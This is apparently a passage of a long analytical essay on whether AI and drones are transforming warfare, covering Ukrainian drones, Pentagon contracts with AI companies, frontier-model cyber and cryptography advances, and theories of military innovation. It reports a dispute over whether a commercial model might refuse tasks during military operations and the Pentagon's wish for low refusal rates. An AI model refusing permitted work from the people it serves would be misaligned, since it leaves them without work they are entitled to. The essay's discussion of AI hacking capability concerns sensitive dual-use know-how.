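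Terminal guidance on FPV drones is an incremental improvement because it makes an existing attack more reliable. The mid-range drones come closer to a qualitative breakthrough. They let small teams hunt single lorries up to 160 km behind the front, and Russia has had to reorganise its supply lines in response. They have also made Russian jamming less valuable, which is the kind of loss that counts under Hundley's test, but jamming is still enough of a problem that the National Guard prefers cables.

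Gains have accumulated more than the short life of each drone suggests, because the software does not depend on the airframe. Makers fit the same kind of module to successive models, and The Fourth Law planned to move from quadcopters to fixed-wing drones and then to drones that drop a bomb and return. American forces are also using this work. A Marine exercise in California in July 2026 included a Hornet launch, and the Hornet's maker was among the winners of the Pentagon's second drone contest.

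## Commercial frontier models: a leap that armed forces did not pay for

Ukraine's guidance modules run on cheap chips because the software only has to follow one object for a few seconds. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, need enormous computing centres, and a few commercial companies build them for office workers, programmers and scientists. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) contrasts AI, which gets most of its funding from commercial industry, with military technologies that governments paid for. Project Hindsight found that Cold War weapons had drawn mostly on defence money.

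### What the companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect their capital spending to reach $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2026) adds Oracle and puts the latest quarter at $230.4 billion, $31.8 billion more than the five companies' operations brought in. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, from a Turkish finance site, puts the original four companies' spending for the first nine months of the year at $496.7 billion, up from $257.4 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's figure is more than $515 billion, perhaps because he counts leased equipment.

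The table compares spending of similar kinds, so it leaves out the Pentagon's request for autonomous vehicles.

| Kind of spending | Companies | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $720–740 billion expected in 2026, four companies | $46.0 billion requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Research | $6.7 billion spent in the first half of 2025, OpenAI alone | $2.2 billion requested for new AI methods in fiscal 2027 |

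The companies' computing total is about 16 times the Pentagon's. The companies' figure includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but the ratio would still be 8 to 1 if only half of it were for AI. The OpenAI figure comes from a 2025 Reuters report citing The Information. It probably includes computing for experiments, which the Pentagon budgets separately, so the research row is only a rough match.

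Government spending on AI is small compared with either column. Denford and colleagues found that federal contracts mentioning AI averaged about $2.9 billion a year in obligations. The four companies spent that much roughly every 30 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

### Renting the result

In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. But HigherGov lists only $2.0 million obligated under OpenAI's agreement, 1 per cent of the ceiling, and GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reported a first payment of about the same size. The Pentagon may have paid OpenAI more under other contracts, including one for classified networks.

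The journalist Sam Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of these contracts through a lawsuit and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon and to build prototypes for uses from logistics to combat. The prototypes became the basis of tools that the Pentagon now runs on classified networks. The Pentagon also wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request, according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

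Most staff access the technology through GenAI.mil, a website that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would add ChatGPT and that the site had passed one million users (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok became available only on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Both handle sensitive but unclassified work on the site.

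By early July, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* still gave the total as "over 1.7 million" at the end of August. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) then reported a weekly figure higher than that total. Either the new models drew in about 300,000 people within a month or officials changed how they count.

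There is little evidence that the site improves the work. In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says that a report to Congress that used to take 200 staff hours now takes five. Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, the total would be 273,000 hours, a year's work for about 145 people in a department of some three million. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* found that users liked the chatbot for memos, slides and award nominations, but some doubted it would ever be a "military force multiplier".

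Classified work could matter more. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use" (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). It did not disclose the prices, and some of the companies had yet to sign formal contracts (Los Angeles Times, *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. She also complained that the Pentagon's only evidence of success was how many people used its AI. That complaint is fair, judging by the public record, although the department would probably keep any combat results secret.

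### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was missing from the May list because talks about putting its model, Claude, on GenAI.mil had failed. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted this with two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. In late February, Hegseth threatened either to declare the company essential to national security or to label it a supply-chain risk, two threats that are hard to reconcile. On 27 February he announced the risk label but allowed up to six months to move to another supplier. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that no American company had received the label before.

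The Pentagon used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the label was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had imposed it to punish Anthropic's public criticism (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026)). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as not requiring a bad motive. The majority found it enough that Claude might refuse a task during an operation, and the government had shown that Claude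 once refused researchers' questions at an agency.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

Hegseth compared Anthropic's conditions to Boeing selling aircraft to the military and then choosing whom it could shoot at. Commanders have reason to worry about a tool that may refuse an order, but the Pentagon had come to depend on a product it neither designed nor owned. In March, Claude was still "deeply embedded" in military systems and in use in the Iran campaign, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. By early May, after Anthropic had released a stronger model,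 the White House was reportedly considering guidance that would let agencies bypass the label (Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*). When a military orders a custom weapon, it can usually settle conditions on its use before paying for development.

### Cyber operations and cryptography

That stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, is the clearest case of a sudden gain in an ability that armed forces value. Because of its skill at hacking, Anthropic limited it in April 2026 to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in exploiting known software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but the practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear.

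Faster exploitation of known flaws most endangers organisations that are slow to repair them, while a much better ability to find unknown flaws would threaten careful organisations too. Seven months is a large jump in a field that moves this fast, but on the existing trend models would have reached the same ability before the end of the year. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

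Cryptography is a stricter test because breaking an opponent's codes would make an established skill worthless, as Hundley's definition of a revolution requires. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption and digital signature. Later that month Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new American standards meant to withstand quantum computers. One described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the standards. It expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to keep moving to the new methods. The US standards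 agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

AI research can also strengthen trust in a cryptographic standard. In October an Anthropic model found that unexplained numbers the National Security Agency had supplied for an American standard came from an ordinary random number generator. This makes a hidden back door much less plausible.

The discoveries with the greatest military value may be unpublished. In early December Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed separate findings about cryptography now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). American officials urged a faster switch to newer methods but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders cannot tell what advantage the findings would give, or to whom. The public results are not revolutionary, and publishing them warned every government at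 once.

Military money played little visible part in these advances. Anthropic and Google trained the models mainly with commercial money, and the Pentagon's agreements pay for prototypes that use such models. Earlier public research did help, since DARPA backed parallel computing in the 1980s. Governments are also customers. OpenAI says its Daybreak Access service speeds up vulnerability research and malware analysis for government cyber defenders, but its announcement gives no measurements.

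### How long a lead lasts

A government gains little lasting advantage from a model that its rivals can soon match with a free download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) calculates that in early December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model by about November 2026. Kimi's maker, Moonshot, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

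Early access to unreleased models could restore some of the lead. Leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so a government that used the unreleased models first would be ahead of the public by the length of the delay. The dispute with Anthropic shows how easily a government can lose that access. The advantage is also short-lived in cyber operations, because once a defender notices an attack and repairs the flaw, the attacker has to find another.

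An advantage based on secret data should last longer. Rivals cannot download submarine recordings that only one navy has made, and the information-sharing terms in the 2025 agreements may help companies adapt their models to such data. But the advantage is narrow and needs renewing, as Maven's trouble with snow and jungle showed.

The number of copies of a model that a country can run may matter as much as how good the model is. In September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, according to Live Science. That is about a century of continuous work by one agent. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the computing power would need about 37 days if the work divided evenly. American companies' spending on data centres could therefore preserve a lead that downloadable models would otherwise erase, but only if armed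 forces have problems that more copies can solve.

### Would AI research bring a decisive advantage?

Some writers expect AI to become good enough at research to make these gaps enormous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI could do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. Companies would then run hundreds of millions of copies and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The resulting systems would speed up weapons research in the same way, so a lead of a year or two, or even months, could be decisive, perhaps against an opponent's nuclear deterrent too. He cites the Gulf War, attributing the US-led coalition's victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

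Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the mechanism in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If software does the research, greater efficiency means more researchers on the same chips. With *r* = 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient, so four times as many researchers work on the next doubling, which takes half as long. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. Progress therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Eth and Davidson think *r* is probably above 1, but they had to infer this from past progress by human researchers, who needed growing amounts of computing power for their experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, extra researchers on the same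 chips will help much less.

The achievements of 2026 make the first half of the argument much more credible than it was in 2024. Anthropic reported that an internal model had found the core of a new algorithm for a famous logic problem on 16 October, with no human input. The algorithm refuted a long-standing assumption about how hard the problem must be. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had been fairly sceptical, wrote in November that AI should match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In a debate Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

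The episode also shows that a research lead can be short. OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October, ten days after Anthropic's model found its algorithm, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check a proof quickly and cheaply, which isn't possible for a missile. Suppose a new missile takes ten years, with three for design, three for flight tests and four for building the factory and training the units. If AI did the design in a week, the missile would still take seven years. Better simulation would shorten the tests, but the simulator has to match reality, and the mismatch between the two was the difficulty when DARPA's dogfighting agents moved into real aircraft. The US Air Force's uncrewed wingmen flew soon after the contracts were signed, but building them in large numbers will take years.

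Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research explains a smaller share of economic growth than people assume, and that most of the gain from AI would come from its spread through ordinary work. If they are right, a country that automated its laboratories but not its factories would design many weapons but produce few of them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove this limit eventually. That is possible, but building the robots would take time, which a rival could use.

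RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd include sudden "wonder weapons" among the problems in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), such as a cyber strike so complete that the victim could not retaliate in kind. But they note that technical breakthroughs have seldom produced weapons with an immediate, decisive effect, and that an institution's culture and procedures have usually mattered more than being first. They treat the atomic bomb as an exception, though the US monopoly on it lasted only four years.

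Opponents would also respond before the advantage was complete. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed likely to bring dominance. Aschenbrenner's own figures also leave less margin than his conclusion suggests. He puts the technological lead in the Gulf War at 20 to 30 years. If weapons research ran at ten times its normal speed, matching that would take an AI lead of two to three years, but the gaps measured in 2026 are three to seven months. A lead could widen if progress kept accelerating, so the calculation does not rule out his scenario.

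The argument for a decisive advantage is strongest in cyber operations, where weapons need no factory and developers can test much of their work on a computer. But defenders' repairs are software too. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing faults it had found. People needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel in the same way. If defenders adopt such tools as quickly as attackers do, faster research may shorten both the time it takes to find a new attack and the time that attack remains effective.

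## Why some programmes changed more than others

In the programmes described so far, higher spending did not go with better results. Replicator's planned budget was about 20 times the cost of the mid-range drones that made Russia move its supply depots. The table compares the programmes on the same five questions.

| Programme | Money and time | Measured gain | Trial or combat | Opponents' response | Later work |
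|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative | About $1 billion, 1983–93 | None against a human driver or pilot | Mostly trials | Untested | Yes, mainly civilian |
| Laser-guided bombs | Total unclear, 1960s to 1972 | One raid wrecked a bridge that over 800 sorties had not | Combat | Hiding and decoys | Yes, satellite-guided bombs |
| F-117 stealth aircraft | $6.6 billion, ready in 1983 | No losses over Baghdad in 1991 | Combat | Serbia shot one down in 1999 | Yes, newer stealth aircraft |
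| Project Maven | At least $329 million, nine years | 20 staff matched a cell of over 2,000 | Exercises, then combat | Camouflage | Yes, up to fire control |
| Gospel and Lavender | Not published | About four times as many strikes a day as in 2014 | Combat | Hamas recruited replacements | Unknown |
| Chinese drone swarms | Not published | None published | Trials | Untested | Larger trials by other teams |
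| DARPA's AI pilots | Under $250 million since about 2020 | 5–0 against an F-16 pilot | Simulator | Untested | Yes, each project used the last |
| Uncrewed wingmen | $1.91 billion since fiscal 2024 | A third of an F-35's price | Trials | Untested | Too early |
| Replicator | About $1 billion planned, two years | Hundreds delivered, thousands promised | Neither reported | Untested | Partly, in buying methods |
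| Drone Dominance | $1 billion planned, two years | 13,440 drones delivered by August 2026 | Contests | Jamming in contests only | Yes, a harder second contest |
| Ukraine's terminal guidance | $50–100 a module, since 2024 | Hit rate up by a sixth to three-quarters for a competent team | Combat | Russian equivalents in about a year | Yes, on new airframes |
| Ukraine's mid-range drones | About $50 million in three months | Attacks up to 160 km behind the front | Combat | Russia moved its depots back | Too early |
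| Commercial frontier models | $720–740 billion on computing in 2026, four companies | Exploiting software flaws, seven months ahead of trend | Tests, and staff work in war | Comparable free models in three to seven months | Yes |

Engineers nearly always learn something, so almost every programme left something that later ones could use, including Strategic Computing, which missed its main targets. The programmes differed much more in whether they gained a lasting advantage over an opponent. Stealth kept its value for years, while Ukraine's lead in guided attack drones lasted about a year.

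Gains also tended to shrink as tests became more like combat, as with Maven and Ukraine's guidance modules. Six of the 13 programmes have no published combat record, so their gains may shrink too.

The table understates how much money matters. Maven's cost excludes the satellites that supply its data, and the price of Ukraine's mid-range drones excludes earlier development and the years of fighting in which crews gained their skills. Still, laser-guided bombs and mid-range drones are among the strongest candidates for a change in kind, and neither was the most expensive item on the list. Both forced opponents to hide, scatter or move their forces to survive.

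### Do revolutions reward whoever invests first?

Krepinevich, in The National Interest, counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, some of which took half a century. He considers them revolutions because armed forces realised within a short time that their old methods no longer worked. A long run of modest results may therefore come before an abrupt change, and a force that waits for proof will be late. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, argues in its strategy paper *Offset-X Evolved* (2025) that the future of warfare is "already here", most visibly in Ukraine. Bowne adds that how quickly the United States and its allies field AI may decide the next war, or deter it.

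Stealth and precision weapons fit this theory best, since the United States invested in them in the 1970s and no other country matched it in 1991. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme is the clearest counterexample. It funded machine vision decades before the technology was good enough for a robot scout, and the Army did not get one from it.

Krepinevich's work supports early investment less strongly than his admirers suggest. The French navy pioneered steam propulsion and armoured ships, but Britain was richer and soon overtook it. France also made much of the early progress in submarines, which Germany then used to far greater effect in the First World War. He finds that the underlying technology often comes from civilian life, as when bell founders discovered that their method for casting church bells also worked for cannon. Ukraine's short-lived leads and the free AI models that trail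 the best commercial ones by months both fit this account, but they do not fit a simple rule that spending first brings a lasting advantage.

His defenders can reply that AI is still young. In 1994 Krepinevich compared the state of precision warfare with that of tanks and aircraft in the early 1920s, before anyone had worked out how to combine them. The comparison is fair, but it can excuse any disappointing programme unless someone sets a deadline for results. Krepinevich thought the new era might arrive within ten or fifteen years or take several decades, and 32 years have passed. In *The "AI RMA"*, Daniels tests AI against Krepinevich's four elements. He expects that in the near term AI will help complete the older revolution, which linked sensors to precise weapons, and is less likely to start a new one, and Maven fits that expectation almost exactly.

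The best recent argument that AI could do more concerns whether it favours quantity over quality, a question considered in the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026). ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's example, in which 300 fighters that can destroy nine enemy aircraft for every one lost face 950 cheap drones. Lanchester's square law, a First World War-era equation, multiplies the quality of a force by the square of its numbers. The fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. A robotic fighter costs an estimated 4.7 times less than a Chinese J-20, so the drone side would also spend about a third less.

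The square law assumes that every aircraft can reach any opponent. If the route is narrow or airfields are few, only some can fight at once. Strength then grows in proportion to numbers, and the fighters win easily, by 2,700 to 950. Price matters just as much. An American uncrewed wingman costs about a third as much as an F-35, so the same money buys three wingmen per fighter. Under the square law, that only matches fighters with a nine-to-one advantage per aircraft. The argument for numbers is strong if the machines are cheap and can reach the battle. Replicator missed its targets for both quantity and delivery date.

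### Does skill matter more than equipment?

Biddle thinks people see military revolutions too often. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that success in modern battle depends mainly on how well a force uses cover, concealment, dispersion and coordination to limit its exposure to fire. He called these methods the modern system. New weapons mostly hurt forces that have not mastered it. A summary by SIWPS, Columbia University's institute of war and peace studies, makes the same point about Ukraine, that how combatants use technology often matters more than changes in the technology.

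In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), Biddle supports this with two historical comparisons. Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half the tanks they started with in a year and a half. Germany lost 113 per cent of its starting number in 1943 alone, yet few people then called the tank obsolete. He estimates that Ukrainian artillery, helped by drones, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First.

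Eight is nearly three times the Second World War figure, so Biddle understates the rise when he describes it as "not by much". Spread over 80 years, however, the increase is about 0.06 casualties a year, compared with roughly 0.04 between the world wars, which looks like a slight acceleration of an old trend. The casualty estimate came from Ukraine's defence ministry. If it was too high, the true rate was lower and Biddle's case is stronger.

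The comparison of tank losses is weaker because losses depend on how often commanders risk their tanks. An army that hides its tanks for fear of drones will lose fewer, even though drones have changed how it fights. Biddle's figures also end in August 2023, before guided attack drones became common.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) extend the argument to the air in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They examine the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and find little support for claims that drones evade air defences, let weak states match strong ones or make close combat unnecessary. Drones were vulnerable to jamming and air defences, needed expensive support and trained crews, and could not find ground forces that hid well. But the study covers large drones of more than 600 kilograms, so it does not directly test the small ones that dominate the fighting in Ukraine. It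 also finds that air warfare depends on technology much more than land warfare does, which narrows Biddle's claim.

The theory fits Kosovo, where Serbian units saved most of their tanks by hiding them. It also fits the units that could not work out how to use Replicator's drones. It fits Ukraine's mid-range drones poorly, because Russian logistics troops may be no less skilled than they were in 2025 but now have to drive farther. An essay on the policy website Republic of Agora (2025) calls the growth of drone warfare in Ukraine "a change in quantity that became a change in quality".

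Biddle's best reply is that Russia will adapt, as it did when it learned to jam the satellite guidance of American HIMARS rockets. Similarly, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* predicted that drones would rarely be "winning weapons", because air defences could shoot them down. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* argues that accounts of drones in Ukraine have exaggerated their performance. Biddle's reply is reasonable, but it becomes weaker the longer Russia's depots stay out of range.

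Burdette's report adds to Biddle's case by arguing that AI can help forces hide as well as find. Software could move decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage and generate false radio traffic, until the enemy's sensor data became too ambiguous for its computers to resolve. According to ScienceBlog, the report also argues that combining data from many sensors belongs to a class of problems, called NP-hard, that no amount of computing can be sure of solving in time. That argument needs care, because algorithms found by AI showed in October 2026 that one famous problem in this class is less hard than mathematicians had assumed, though still not easy. It is a firmer argument that computers cannot analyse information they do not have.

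### The cost of reorganising

Biddle's concept of skill applies to troops in battle, whereas Horowitz studies why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others do not. His 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains this by two requirements, which Ding and Dafoe summarise as financial resources and organisational capital. The first depends on the price of the equipment, and the second on how much a force must change its units, training and careers. Rich countries quickly copy an innovation that is expensive but suits their existing units. One that is cheap but disruptive can let a small or new force overtake a large, old one.

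Terminal guidance was cheap and fitted into existing drone teams, so it spread to both sides within about a year, as this theory predicts. Maven also fits the theory, because the 18th Airborne Corps changed its procedures while it tested the software. The slower progress of the rest of the Pentagon is consistent with it too. *Foundations of Future Defense*, by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, described a department built around ships, planes and tanks, whose procedures made it economically irrational for many start-ups to work with it. The commission wanted a defence secretary to concentrate on speeding up adoption.

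Officers may also resist a technology that threatens their authority. According to Ding and Dafoe, the US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. A captain had been master of his ship at sea, but radio let officials on land give him orders. Full integration required the First World War, acts of Congress and presidential orders.

Horowitz's theory does little to explain whether a technology will work. Strategic Computing had money and interested users, and its robot vehicle still failed. The theory is also easy to fit to events afterwards, because one can always credit a success to some reorganisation or blame a failure on an officer who resisted. Horowitz addresses this by looking at traits that anyone can observe beforehand, such as how narrowly a force defines its main task, how old its structures are and how much it spends on experiments. Few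 accounts of military AI have done this, so the cases in the table that fit the theory are weaker evidence for it than they look.

RAND similarly expects exploiting AI to be as much an organisational challenge as a technical one. Commanders would still set goals and let local units choose how to reach them, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not. RAND does not expect AI to move all decisions either to one headquarters or to the machines at the front.

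### Is AI more like electricity than like a weapon?

Ding and Dafoe expect AI to change war as widely and gradually as electricity did. They predict that the militaries able to draw on a strong civilian industry will gain most, because civilian uses of AI far outnumber military ones, so the technology develops mostly outside the armed forces.

They test this by comparing Britain with Russia in the years up to the First World War. The Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. But Russia had no leading electrical company and imported essential parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its troops were short of equipment and people who could encrypt messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

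Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best classes matched foreign ones, which is evidence against blaming this lag on general backwardness or conservative officers. The comparison is better controlled than most case studies because the country and period are the same, but it is only one comparison, and the submarines depended on German engines.

The theory correctly predicts the main feature of military AI in 2026, that commercial companies build the strongest models and the Pentagon pays to use them. It also fits the many private suppliers in China's procurement notices. Its timetable fits less well. If AI followed electricity's schedule, its full military effect would arrive around the 2050s, four decades after the advances of the early 2010s, but American staff were already using Maven and commercial language models in the war with Iran in 2026.

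Ding and Dafoe could reply that a technology can be in use well before it transforms a military. The British fleet had radio in 1900, but its worldwide network was still patchy in 1914. A more serious difficulty for their argument is that AI may speed up its own spread by doing research, which electricity could not do. They also acknowledge that new technologies may now spread faster than they used to.

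Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz's 2018 argument that AI developed for civilian use would spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces, though Horowitz also gave reasons for doubt, including the cost of computing. So far the evidence supports Horowitz on models, which spread within months, and Ding and Dafoe on the engineers, data and habits needed to use them well, which spread more slowly. Ding and Dafoe expect a broad base of ordinary AI engineers to matter more than a few star researchers.

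The history of military electronics also shows the risk of funding research by forecast. In the 1890s popular writers expected electric rays that would destroy armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did more than almost anyone to electrify the navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". That same year the Russians jammed Japanese radio in the first known use of electronic warfare.

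### Can rivals copy the leader?

Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money, contrary to the usual assumption. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to HMS Dreadnought, but China has struggled to match American stealth fighters. If they are right, the benefits of a leader's spending accumulate, because each generation of engineers inherits skills that spies cannot steal. In *The Diplomat*'s *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they gave the example of jet engines, where even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Knowing an engine's design is a long way from being able to make it reliable enough.

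Stealth supports the argument that complex weapons are hard to copy, since rivals took decades to field anything like the F-117. The advantage has eroded since that argument was made. A 2025 paper on The Republic of Agora describes Chinese fighters as increasingly able to pierce American air superiority. Critics also questioned whether complexity alone explains why rivals are slow to copy weapons. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points to export controls and intellectual property law, which would be less necessary if weapons were too hard to copy. It adds that countries can obtain advanced technology by buying arms.

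The theory is weakest for AI software, because rivals can match a leading model within months. It also fits cheap drones poorly. Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, expected the cost and complexity of the supporting systems to prevent drones from redistributing military power. Ukraine has far less money than Russia but has used drones to nearly halt the Russian advance, although many other things changed at the same time.

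Ukraine's drones are easy to copy, but the units that fly them rely on Starlink, which only a few countries or companies could have built. By the same reasoning, data centres and secret data are more likely than the models themselves to give a lasting lead in AI.

American policy therefore faces a trade-off. Buying very large numbers of cheap, simple machines may give the United States the advantage that Lanchester's equations predict for the larger force, but an enemy can copy a $5,000 drone much sooner than an F-35 because the drone is less complex. Competing on numbers would then favour the country with the bigger factories, which for small drones is China.

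### Why the cases cannot settle it

Most of the programmes fit more than one theory. Maven's progress fits the theory that reorganisation matters most, but it also fits the theory that AI is like electricity, if Palantir stands for a strong civilian industry. With 13 programmes and five theories, and several things changing at once in each programme, nobody can isolate one cause. The sample is also biased, because failures often stay secret. Suppose a government runs 20 classified programmes, of which four succeed. If it announces all four successes and two of the 16 failures leak, outsiders will conclude that two-thirds of the programmes worked, when only a fifth did. Secrecy can also bias the sample the other way, since a government may hide its best weapons.

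The problem is worse for China. RAND (2026) relied on the PLA's own publications and statements, which show what its writers hope for and worry about but not how well a weapon works. Even insiders may not know this, since the paper posted on the Republic of Agora argues that the Pentagon cannot yet confidently predict the effects of AI in sensitive uses and recommends analytical tools to help it do so. In Ukraine, both armies have reason to hide their casualties and ammunition use, the two numbers Biddle used to calculate his artillery rate, according to *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology*, a reply to Biddle reposted by Almendron.

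Programmes also choose their own measures of success. Maven reported the size of a targeting cell, Replicator counted machines, and Ukrainian manufacturers quoted hit rates from tests they had designed. Each chose a measure it expected to do well on, and only Replicator did badly on the one it chose. A common measure, such as the cost of destroying a given target against an opponent who fights back, would allow comparison, but armed forces would have to publish the information they most want to keep from their enemies.

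Finally, the programmes faced very different opponents. Iraq in 1991, Hamas and Iran were all much weaker in the air than the countries that attacked them, so any new system would probably have looked effective. According to *The drone revolution?*, an academic article, most studies of how well drones work cover American wars of intervention, which are too narrow to yield general lessons. Ukraine is the only case in the table in which both sides can build and adapt the technology on a large scale, but it is a land war fought from trenches, so it may be a poor guide to a fight over the Taiwan Strait.

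Allies who buy the same product may provide a better test. NATO and Poland have both acquired Maven, but their staffs have not spent years rebuilding their procedures around it, as the 18th Airborne Corps did. If Polish officers match the Corps in a common exercise, the software accounts for most of the Corps's results. If they lag far behind, the case for Horowitz's and Biddle's explanations becomes much stronger. The test would work only if the organisers chose the measure in advance and published the result either way.
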